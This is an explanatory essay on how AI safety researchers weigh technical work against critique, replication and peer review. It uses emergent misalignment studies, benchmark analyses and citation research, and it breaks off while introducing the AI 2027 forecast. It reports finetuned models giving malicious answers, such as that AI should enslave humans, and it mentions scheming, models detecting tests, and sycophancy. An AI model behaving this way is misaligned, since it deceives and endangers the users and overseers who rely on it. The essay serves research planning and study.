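# How AI safety researchers divide their time between technical work and critique

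## What AI safety researchers produce and for whom

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers disagree about what it includes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term for every effort to prevent or reduce harm over a system's life, including organisational rules and government standards. It reserves "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's aims and behaviour compatible with human values even in the worst case. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of the field, counts only technical work against large unintended harms from future systems, and leaves out policy, security and misuse.

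Technical AI safety work covers a fairly standard list of topics, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Development covers methods that builders apply before release, and control covers monitoring and intervention afterwards. Societal resilience means preparing institutions for failures that happen anyway.

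AI safety researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in university groups, at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some work alone on grants. Much of the money outside the companies comes from a few donors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

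Where someone works limits what they can produce. University researchers rarely have the computing power or the access to study the internals of the newest models. Company researchers may have more access, but they need permission to publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. If this single account is right, some company researchers avoid projects they expect never to publish.

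### Kinds of output

A finding known as emergent misalignment can illustrate most of what researchers produce, because other people have since replicated it, criticised it, peer-reviewed it and explained it to the public.

Technical work is research that produces a new experiment, method, theorem, dataset or tool. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Finetuning is a short extra round of training on chosen examples, and in these examples an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. When the team then asked the models open questions on unrelated subjects, they often gave malicious answers, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same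 flawed code as teaching material, so the code alone cannot explain it. The main users of such a result are other researchers, who look for explanations and remedies.

Replication means repeating a study, exactly or with changes, to see whether its result holds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging in size from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, and reports results from two training runs with different random seeds for all but one model. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, came out more misaligned in both runs. Three showed a clear effect in only one run, and seven showed no such effect. Size seems to matter, though a model with 120 billion parameters showed no effect.

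Anyone planning to study emergent misalignment on a small open model would want to know this before paying for the computing time. At least one later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), uses the replication's figure of two in twelve as an outside limit on its own claims. Replications are mainly meant to change readers' beliefs or plans in this way.

A critique is a published argument or test showing that a specific claim, method or research programme is wrong, weak or overstated. A research programme is a line of work that several people pursue with shared assumptions and methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the misalignment reported in earlier papers but argues that it is much more brittle than they implied. A handful of well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of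 the responses in the training data. When the experimenters evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. This finding weakens claims about how permanent or reversible the misalignment is more than it weakens the claim that the misalignment exists.

Other critiques challenge a whole research programme. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. In the passage Transformer quotes, it warns that researchers who worry about AI may over-interpret what they see, and that a small, overlapping set of people writes most of the papers. Such an argument is as useful to funders as to researchers, because it bears on what to fund next.

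Peer review is an expert's assessment of one paper, written for its editors, authors or readers. Usually only the editors and authors see it, but *Nature* published the referees' reports on the emergent misalignment paper, with the authors' replies, in a *Peer Review File*. The first referee begins by restating the main result and the condition under which it goes away, which gives outsiders a useful summary from someone other than the authors.

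A survey, also called a literature review, is a structured account of many works on one subject. Surveys vary widely in how much work goes into them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* for policymakers. Their writing team had more than 30 members, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did senior scientists, companies and civil society groups. The report makes no policy recommendations. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry of a review that organises 800 links, and its writers say they are specialists in almost none of it. They wanted to help new researchers find their bearings, learn the standing critiques and work out whom to ask for better information. Two hours an entry may well be enough for that purpose, though it would not be enough for a minister deciding on a law.

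Distillation means rewriting existing research so that more people can understand it with less effort. For example, Nature Asia's plain-language summary of the emergent misalignment paper gives the result, a suggested cause and the main open question in a few sentences. Distillation is most useful to newcomers and people outside the field, and adds little for specialists who have read the original.

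A reading list is even shorter. It is a selection of works, arranged in order or with brief comments, meant to save readers the time of finding them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a website, has a page on weak-to-strong generalisation, the attempt to supervise strong models with weaker ones. The page includes a one-sentence explanation of the idea, a description of how its supporters hope it will help, the names of a few people and a list of papers.

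The categories overlap. *An Emergent Mirage* is a critique, but it needed new finetuning experiments. Surveys can also make new arguments. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues contend that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention is insufficient, so they treat societal resilience as a separate area. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the hardest to categorize. It surveys 69,290 conference papers, using language models to classify them, and reports new measurements, but its conclusion is a critique. Silva concludes that safety research ignores racism, because none of the 2,182 papers counted as safety research named Black communities. To study how researchers divide their time, it is easier to sort hours than papers. An hour spent rerunning someone's experiment counts as replication, even if the resulting paper reads as a critique.

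### Where the work appears

Most work first appears as a preprint, a paper posted to a public archive (usually arXiv) before peer review, mainly because this is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI.

Machine learning papers are refereed and published mainly through conferences, rather than through journals as in most sciences. By Silva's count, safety papers made up 0.5% of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to roughly 1,300. Silva used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, and the count depends on that model and on Silva's definition of safety, so the growth is more reliable than the exact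 level.

AI companies also publish on their own websites, so *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) listed the safety research of three companies by going through their web posts by hand as well as searching arXiv. Researchers also exchange ideas in person at meetings such as the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), whose programme committee came from Google DeepMind, a university and two non-profits.

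Researchers also post on LessWrong, a discussion site open to many subjects, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. People become members of the Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, mostly through good posts on LessWrong; a job in alignment is not enough. Readers comment quickly and sometimes in great depth, but no editor makes sure that a qualified person checks each post. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, they said that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy.

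The same research can appear in several of these venues. Betley's team described emergent misalignment in an Alignment Forum post, *Emergent misalignment*, and in a 2025 paper. *Nature* published a version in January 2026. Many researchers therefore had the chance to build on the finding before the journal's referees finished reviewing it.

It is hard to say how much AI safety research is never peer reviewed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed papers and notes that this leaves out a significant part of the field. Almost none of the work on safety cases for alignment seems to have been peer reviewed. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) states that none of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment has had formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast, though its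 list is illustrative rather than a sample.

Navaie looked for stronger checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The evidence is thin because the sample was small and only one person coded the papers. Timing also partly explains the result, since authors can seldom cite a replication of a paper they have not yet published, but an outside audit could be done before publication.

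### The choice in front of one researcher

A researcher with a free month can contribute to any of these kinds of work. Which one they should choose depends partly on what everyone else is already doing.

Write $x$ for the work that other people will do in any case, $a$ for the way our researcher might spend the month, and $W$ for the total value of the field's work. The value of the month to the field is then

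$$V(a \mid x) = W(x + a) - W(x).$$

This is its counterfactual value, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. The best choice for the field is the $a$ with the highest $V$, and the opportunity cost of any choice is the $V$ of the best alternative. Average value is a poor guide to this choice because it can differ from marginal value, the value of one more month of work. Technical work could account for nearly all the value the field has produced, while another month of it would be worth less than a month of checking. The reverse could also be true.

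An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of a replication depends on $x$. Suppose ten researchers a month start projects that rest on a published finding, and each project takes 100 hours. Suppose also that a published replication would lead two of the ten to drop their projects, because the finding fails in the models they use. The replication then saves 200 hours a month. If nobody else would have checked the finding for a year, a month's work (about 160 hours) saves 2,400 hours. If another team is going to publish the same check two months later, the same work saves 400 hours, a sixth as much.

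A paper's value to the researcher's career, meaning its effect on jobs, grants, degrees and reputation, hardly depends on how far behind another team was. A hiring committee reading a list of publications has no easy way to see that gap. Peer review can also be useful to the field without helping the reviewer's career. Refereeing for the big conferences is hard and unpaid, and a careful report that saves a paper from a serious error may do nothing for the person who wrote it.

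Career value has some relevance to the field, since a researcher who fails to get the next grant may have to stop doing safety research. The work that a better position makes possible belongs in $V$, discounted for the chance that someone else in that position would have done it just as well. Salary and standing benefit the researcher and can be good reasons for choosing a project, but they do not make the project more useful to anyone else.

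## Comparing an hour of technical work with an hour of critique

A researcher who divides a year between technical work and critique can use a rule from economics and shift time to the activity with the higher marginal value, meaning the value that one more hour would add. Extra hours in one activity usually add less as they accumulate, so each shift brings the two marginal values closer together. Once they are equal, no small shift improves the total value.

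Here is an example in which every number is an invention. The researcher has 40 weeks. Spending $t$ weeks on technical work produces $10\sqrt{t}$ units of value, and spending $c$ weeks on critique produces $6\sqrt{c}$. The square roots build in diminishing returns, since four times as many weeks give only twice the value. The task is to maximise

$$10\sqrt{t} + 6\sqrt{c} \quad \text{with} \quad t + c = 40.$$

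After $t$ weeks of technical work and $c$ weeks of critique, additional technical work adds value at a rate of $5/\sqrt{t}$ units per week, and additional critique at $3/\sqrt{c}$. Total value is highest when these rates are equal, which gives $c/t = 9/25$. Over 40 weeks, the best split is therefore about 29.4 weeks of technical work and 10.6 weeks of critique. This split is worth 73.8 units, compared with 63.2 for technical work alone.

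Technical work matters more in this example. It produces more than critique for any equal amount of time, and it accounts for 54.2 of the 73.8 units. But someone who did only technical work would gain just 0.8 units from the fortieth week, whereas spending that week on critique instead would have added 6.

Averages can mislead in the same way. Imagine that ten weeks on a new tool have produced 100 units and that an eleventh week would add 1. Three weeks of critique have produced 12 units, and a fourth would add 3. Technical work has the better average, 10 units a week against 4, and critique is still the better use of next week. (Square-root curves happen to hide this mistake, because the marginal value is always half the average.)

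### Whether someone else would do it

The value of a piece of work also depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done it anyway. The essay *Replaceability* gives the example of a surgeon who would perform about 4,000 life-saving operations in a full career. If she retires halfway through, other surgeons save the remaining 2,000 patients, so her counterfactual value is far below the number of operations she performs.

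If there is an even chance that someone else would write our researcher's critique equally well and equally soon, the expected value of $c$ weeks of critique falls to $3\sqrt{c}$, and the best amount falls from 10.6 weeks to about 3.3. Adding critique to a year of technical work then gains 2.8 units instead of 10.5.

The same discount has to apply to technical work. If there is also an even chance that another team would produce the technical results, both curves halve and the best split returns to 29.4 and 10.6. A researcher who applies the discount only to critiques will therefore write too few of them.

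It is hard to say which kind of work is more replaceable. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 analysis of 521 papers and posts, used a language model to judge how far each main result depended on access to the most capable AI systems of its time. The model put only 13 of the 477 contributions it could score in the fully dependent group. If the labels are right, many people outside the big companies could have done most of this technical work. The evidence is weak, since the author checked ten labels by hand and agreed with only five, though none of the disagreements involved the fully dependent group. Even when many people could have done a project, it might be that nobody else would have. For critique, the missing replications in Navaie's pilot study are a small hint that checks often go undone.

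The careers charity 80,000 Hours helped popularise replaceability and then apologised for presenting it too simply. Its post *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives several reasons why a worker's true impact may be close to their apparent impact. An employer may find nobody else suitable, or the top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who would have taken the job is also free to do something useful elsewhere.

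That last effect is less reliable in research. A rejected job applicant knows that someone else got the job, but a researcher working privately on the same critique may not learn of the overlap until the other version appears. Announcing a critique early can save a colleague weeks of work, which also have value in the example.

When colleagues share a goal, a task can be worth taking on even if someone else could do it. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, one participant describes a legal question that a person with the right background answered in perhaps ten minutes. The participant's colleagues would have found the answer after hours or days, so the counterfactual value of those ten minutes was the time they saved everyone else. By the same reasoning, a specialist who spots the flaw in a proof in an afternoon is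 useful even if a less experienced reader would have found it within a month.

### Where the rule fails

With square-root curves, the best split always includes some of each activity, because the first moments of either have a very high marginal value. In practice, a critic often spends weeks learning a subfield or getting someone else's code to run before producing anything. In the example, critique remains worthwhile if this start-up period is shorter than about 10.6 weeks, or shorter than 3.3 weeks if there is an even chance that someone else would write it. A researcher who needs four weeks to start should therefore write the critique if nobody else will, and stick to technical work if there is an even chance that someone else will.

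When both activities have increasing returns, the split that equalises their marginal values is the worst one. Suppose that $t$ weeks of technical work are worth $0.04t^2$ and $c$ weeks of critique are worth $0.03c^2$, so that each week spent on an activity is worth more than the one before. The marginal values are equal at 17.1 weeks of technical work and 22.9 of critique, and this split is worth 27.4 units. Spending the whole year on critique would be worth 48 units, and spending it all on technical work would be worth 64. Someone whose skill in one activity grows quickly with practice may be in this position, and would then do better to specialise.

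A smooth curve can also hide how much of the value comes from a few projects. If one project in twenty is worth 100 units and the others are worth 1 each, the average is about 6. A researcher who can tell that the current project is the big one should not interrupt it for an ordinary critique. Otherwise, the researcher has to value every project at about 6, and it may be worth spending some time finding out which is the big one. Critiques may vary just as much in value, since most change nothing and a few prevent a serious mistake.

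Timing matters most when a critique could inform a decision. Suppose a foundation will decide in three weeks whether to renew a research programme. A critique might be worth 20 units if it arrives before the decision and 4 if it arrives a month after. The researcher should then write the critique first, even if most of the year should go to technical work.

### Extra hours and joint products

When deciding whether to write a critique, the relevant time is what it adds to the work the researcher would have done anyway. Suppose a critique takes 60 hours, including 25 spent reading a paper and running its code, both of which the researcher's own project required. The critique then adds only 35 hours. If it is worth 70 units, it returns 2 units per added hour, but only about 1.2 if all 60 hours are counted. If technical work is worth 1.5 units an hour, the critique is the better use of time,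 though counting all 60 hours would make it look worse. The same reasoning applies to summaries, because the writer of a digest such as the Alignment Newsletter would read many of the papers in any case.

The same applies to the benefits. An idea for an experiment counts as a return on the 35 extra hours if it comes from writing the critique, but not if it comes from the reading, because the researcher would have had it without the critique.

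The same work often produces both a technical result and a critique, because the two activities use the same skills and often the same experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* tested other people's claims, but anyone designing a remedy for misaligned models can use its finding about response length. Technical work also produces critiques, since people who build on a method are well placed to discover its faults.

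The example can include this through an added term $\sqrt{tc}$, which is large only when the researcher does a good deal of both. The best split then moves to 24.7 weeks of technical work and 15.3 of critique. The size of the added term is as arbitrary as the rest of the example. The direction of its effect is more reliable, because when each activity makes the other more productive, an extra hour on the one that gets less time adds more.

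### Estimating the value of technical work

To compare the two, a researcher needs at least a rough idea of what technical work is worth relative to critique. Paul Christiano tried to judge the value of his own technical work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. He argued that researchers can't do much about harder problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of RLHF. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

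Christiano's critics replied that RLHF made AI products more useful and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He and a critic in the comments also estimated how much later powerful AI would arrive if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, which used RLHF. Christiano estimated a delay of 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

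Much of the disagreement was about replaceability, which Christiano called "a huge correction term" in such estimates. He thought that RLHF was certain to arrive eventually, and that ChatGPT would have done about as well with ordinary training on good example conversations. He thought it made more sense to ask how much sooner the release had brought investment than to credit it with the whole sum. The critic doubted that the alternative training would have worked, and later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence. The critic considered the chatbot unfit to sell and believed, based on another person's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

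Christiano thought the most compelling argument against his work's impact was about timing. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not succeed with models of GPT-3's generation and only began to work later, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the method and spent that time on ideas that worked at a smaller scale.

The two ranges do not overlap, although both came from informed people looking back at one of the best-known results in the field. Both estimates also covered only the possible harm. Christiano gave reasons for thinking the benefit was large but did not put a figure on it.

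In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that score each model, measure anything besides general ability. They collected results for 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found the single dimension along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the correlation, on a scale from −100% to 100%, between the models' ranking by capabilities and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

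| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

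TruthfulQA scores rise with a model's general capability, so a developer could raise them just by training a bigger model. For comparison with this correlation, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A safety technique that raises a TruthfulQA score by a few points may only bring forward an improvement that was coming anyway, in which case its counterfactual value is small. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so progress on it is less likely to come from building more capable models alone.

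The study can't show that any particular technique was worthless, because it may improve truthfulness in a model of fixed ability even if ability explains most of the differences in truthfulness between models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the same correlations may not hold for current ones.

More recent work suggests that the link between a score and actual harm is still loose. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only known risks with predefined triggers, and that 79% rely mainly on a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The reviewers suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

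$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}.$$

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Adjusted for how common each kind of request is, the estimated failure rates are about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. (The published figure for violent content can't be right, because it is higher than the listed prevalence of such requests. Two prevalence values seem to have been swapped.) The most common of the four categories is over 100 times as common as the rarest, so raising the refusal rate by one percentage point can prevent far more bad answers in one category than in another. The formula doesn't account for how much harm each answer does.

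Few researchers collect the missing data. According to Silva, 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, 0.8% draw on deployed systems, and 0.4% audit them.

Another approach is to ask experts. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 researchers rate areas from a list of 105, with each person rating only areas they knew. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and separately how far they agreed that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The second question is about the value of additional funding, which makes this survey unusually relevant here. The team multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25.

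Research on how abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. All three people who rated its importance gave it the maximum of 5. If one of them had answered 3, the area would have scored 18.4 and dropped out of the top five. The estimate for overseeing and monitoring AI agents, in fourth place, is a little more reliable because nine people rated it. The team recruited mainly people who had written key papers in each area, who may favor their own subject, and only about a tenth of those invited took part. Every item was a technical area, so the ratings can help researchers choose between technical projects, but not between technical work and critique.

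Researchers sometimes publish a verdict on their own programme, which deserves attention because it is awkward to give. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, explained that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems on which it could measure progress with test tasks. It recommended that, "on the margin", more researchers with the same goals do likewise. This advice is about what the next researcher should work on, so the earlier work may still have been worthwhile. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on models that can tell when they are being tested, in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity had proved more effective than complex methods.

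In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton could not have predicted how a theory of mechanics would change the world, especially before he had it. If most of the value comes from a few such breakthroughs, measurable progress on test tasks may be a poor guide to where they will come from. But the objection doesn't help researchers choose between two speculative projects, and someone could use it to defend almost any such project.

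Defenders of interpretability also point to results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several, beginning with a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that led its inventors to a record-breaking classifier. Later discoveries improved the design of language and vision models. These are real returns on technical work, but most are performance gains, and their value for safety can be disputed in the same way as RLHF's.

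Technical safety work could even have negative value. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that cautious companies will adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. This depends on the measures being burdensome to adopt and on there being no strong policy effort to spread them evenly. RLHF doesn't fit the argument well, since it made products better and even a reckless company had reason to use it. Critics complained instead that it sped up the companies that used it. A researcher can often guess before starting whether a technique will slow down or speed up the companies that use it, and therefore which of the two dangers to worry about.

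With estimates this poor, the value of technical work in the invented example could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the 10 should be a 5, the best amount of critique is 23.6 weeks, and if it should be a 20, the best amount is 3.3. But a wrong split loses less value than that range suggests. Someone who sticks to 10.6 weeks of critique loses about 6% of the achievable value if the true figure is 5, and 3% if it is 20. Writing no critique loses 14% if the 10 was right and 36% if the true figure is 5. The 6% and 3% losses depend on diminishing returns and little start-up time, so a researcher who would first need two months to learn a subfield may lose more.

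## When a critique changes what other researchers do

Most of a critique's value lies in what other people do after reading it. Someone has to be relying on a claim that is wrong, the critic has to show that it is wrong, and the people relying on it have to notice and change their plans. If any of these steps fails, the critique saves no work, so the chances multiply:

$$V = p\,q\,u\,G - (1-p)\,f\,u\,L - c.$$

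Here $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, and $q$ is the chance that the critic can show the error if there is one. Uptake, $u$, is how much readers change their beliefs or plans because of the critique, measured here as the share of the dependent work they redirect. $G$ is what the field would gain if they redirected all of it. The second term allows for mistakes by critics: $f$ is the chance of seeming to refute a sound claim, and $L$ is what the field would lose if everyone acted on the false refutation. The critic's own time is $c$.

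Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers are about to put 20 researcher-years into projects that build on one published claim. (A researcher-year is one person's work for a year, taken here as 48 weeks.) There is a 0.3 chance that the claim is wrong, and a 0.5 chance that a critic could show it. If the claim is wrong, switching to other projects would recover half the value of the 20 years. With full uptake and no mistakes by the critic, the critique is worth

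$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 20 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \text{ researcher-years},$$

or 72 working weeks. A critique that takes four weeks therefore breaks even at an uptake of 4/72, or 5.6%. If 20 people were each planning a year of work, slightly more than one of them would have to change course.

The critic finds and shows an error only 15% of the time, though. The other 85% of these four-week efforts save nobody any work, so a critic who goes by the usual result will give up too soon. (A failed attack on a sound claim can also give people better reason to trust it, which the formula leaves out.)

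Because the four factors multiply, moderate optimism about each can greatly inflate the estimate of a critique's value. Halving any one of them doubles the break-even uptake to 11.1%. Halving all four cuts the value at full uptake from 72 weeks to 4.5 and raises the break-even uptake to 89%. The break-even uptake also doubles if a week of the critic's own technical work is worth two weeks of the work that the critique would rescue.

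A critic can improve these odds by stopping early. If one week of reading is enough to tell whether the claim is wrong, and the critic spends the other three weeks only if it is wrong, the average time spent falls from 4 weeks to 1.9 and the break-even uptake falls to 2.6%. Delay worsens the odds, because a critique can redirect only work that people have not yet done. If researchers will do the 20 years of work at an even rate over the next two calendar years, a critique that arrives six months late can influence only 15 of those years, and its break-even uptake is 7.4%.

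### Uptake in other sciences

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether critiques change what researchers do, in AI safety or elsewhere, so the available evidence comes mostly from citations. *Do rebuttals affect future science?* (2011), by Banobi, Branch and Hilborn, examined seven widely cited fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* that other scientists had rebutted in print. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and the 24 rebuttals 323 times, and the originals averaged 17 times as many citations a year as the rebuttals.

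The three researchers also sorted the citations by attitude. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011), only 5% of the nearly 3,000 citations of the originals were critical. Papers that cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original, while papers that cited no rebuttal accepted it without question. Some papers cited a rebuttal as if it supported the original. The originals were cited at the same rate after the rebuttals appeared as before.

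Seven papers from one field are a small sample, but a much larger study reached a similar result. For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected over 3,000 critical letters, short articles that a journal publishes to criticise a particular paper, from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and the *Physical Review* physics journals. They matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field, of similar age and with a similar number of citations when the letter appeared. They then compared how fast each paper's citations grew over the next three years.

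Citations to criticised papers did not differ significantly in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or *Physical Review Letters*. In the other physics journals the criticised papers gained slightly more citations, but Chen and colleagues note that this result would not be significant under a stricter test. They also followed the criticised researchers' output and citations for five years after the letter and found no clear effect. Letters published in the same year as the paper they criticised may be an exception, since those papers' citations grew more slowly than expected in three of the journals. That could be noise, but it fits the point about delay.

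An average effect near zero could hide a few devastating letters among many trivial ones. Some articles in the sample were also not really critiques. When the team read a selection from *PNAS*, only 65% were valid instances of criticism. Still, the team's manual review found that most letters rested on substantial work, such as new data or a partial replication. The team thinks few people read them. In the first years after a letter appeared, about 10% of the papers that cited a target in the general journals also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for the physics journals. Both shares fell over time.

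This suggests splitting uptake into the share of affected researchers who come across the critique and the share of those who then change their plans. The second share may be fairly high. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which scientists who saw a contradictory replication revised their beliefs about the original study. If 10% of the affected researchers see the four-week critique in the example and all of them act on it, it is worth 7.2 weeks. If only half act, it is worth 3.6 weeks, less than the four weeks it took.

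Many journals make it hard to publish a critique. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, read the rules of 330 journals, the 15 with the highest impact factors in each of 22 disciplines. Of these, 207 accepted critiques of papers they had published. Journals that set limits typically allowed 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words, and *The Lancet* gave critics two weeks. In computer science, 7 of the 15 journals accepted critiques.

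The team then randomly selected ten research articles from 2018 from each journal that accepted critiques (one journal had published only six) and checked whether each article's web page linked to a critique. Only 39 of the 2,066 pages did, or 1.9%. The team also counted the share of the journals' published items that were critiques, which was 5.6%. This figure is higher partly because journals had published some critiques without linking them to the original articles, and readers of those articles are most likely to miss these critiques.

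The 39 articles drew 58 critiques. The original authors replied to 44, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions stood. Two critiques led to a published correction. Most of the critiques gave the authors little reason to change their minds, since they were around 250 words long and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge whether the replies were justified. Even so, a critic's plan will probably fail if it depends on the authors conceding.

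### What citations miss

A paper can collect citations because other people are attacking it. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination to autism is still widely cited, although *The Lancet* retracted it. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* classified 1,153 works that cited the paper and found that 838 (73%) cited it negatively. Someone who only counted citations would take all of these as signs of influence. This objection does not apply to the fisheries study, which sorted the citations by attitude and found very few critical ones.

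A successful refutation may also leave no trace in later papers, because researchers stop citing both sides. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen said this was normal in their field, and *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper* warns critics to expect it. If this happened often, criticised papers should have lost citations relative to their matched controls, but they did not. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* looked at disagreement expressed in ordinary papers rather than in letters. It compared papers disputed for the first time with papers that had received exactly as many citations that year, and found little difference in citations in the years that followed.

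But these comparisons could easily miss a critique's effect on the readers who matter most. Suppose 400 papers cite a finding, 380 of them in passing and 20 by people whose next project depends on it. If a critique persuades all 20 to stop building on the finding, it loses only 5% of its citations. A study would struggle to tell this from chance, even though the critique changed the plans of everyone whose next project depended on the finding. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this possibility. They found that papers citing a critical letter tended to be close in topic to its target, while researchers in distant fields were more likely to miss the letter.

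Citations also leave out decisions that never become papers. A funder who turns down a proposal, or a student who picks a different project, has nowhere to cite the critique that persuaded them. In AI safety, much of the discussion happens on forums and inside companies, so citation counts will miss even more of it than they do in physics.

Machine learning's reliance on conferences makes critiques harder to find. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the main conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction to one. They propose a separate conference track for refutations. Their examples suggest that few readers of a paper see the critiques of it. A reply in the journal *Distill* to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) has about 2% as many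 citations as the paper. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. To learn this, a reader has to piece together comments from several websites.

The Alignment Forum may do better in this respect, since critical comments appear on the same page as the post, where readers may see them. Commenters at The Scholarly Kitchen proposed a similar remedy for journals, and an editor replied that the *Nature* journals already linked corrections and original papers to each other. Those links cover errors that the journal has acknowledged, whereas a rebuttal may remain in dispute.

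### The AI 2027 timelines model

One critique of *AI 2027* has an unusually well documented effect. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and soon automates the economy. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in 2025 with several appendices and the code for its simulations. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

In one appendix, forecasters predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task its best engineer could do, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods started from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters used an 80% success rate. They extended the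 trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, then allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

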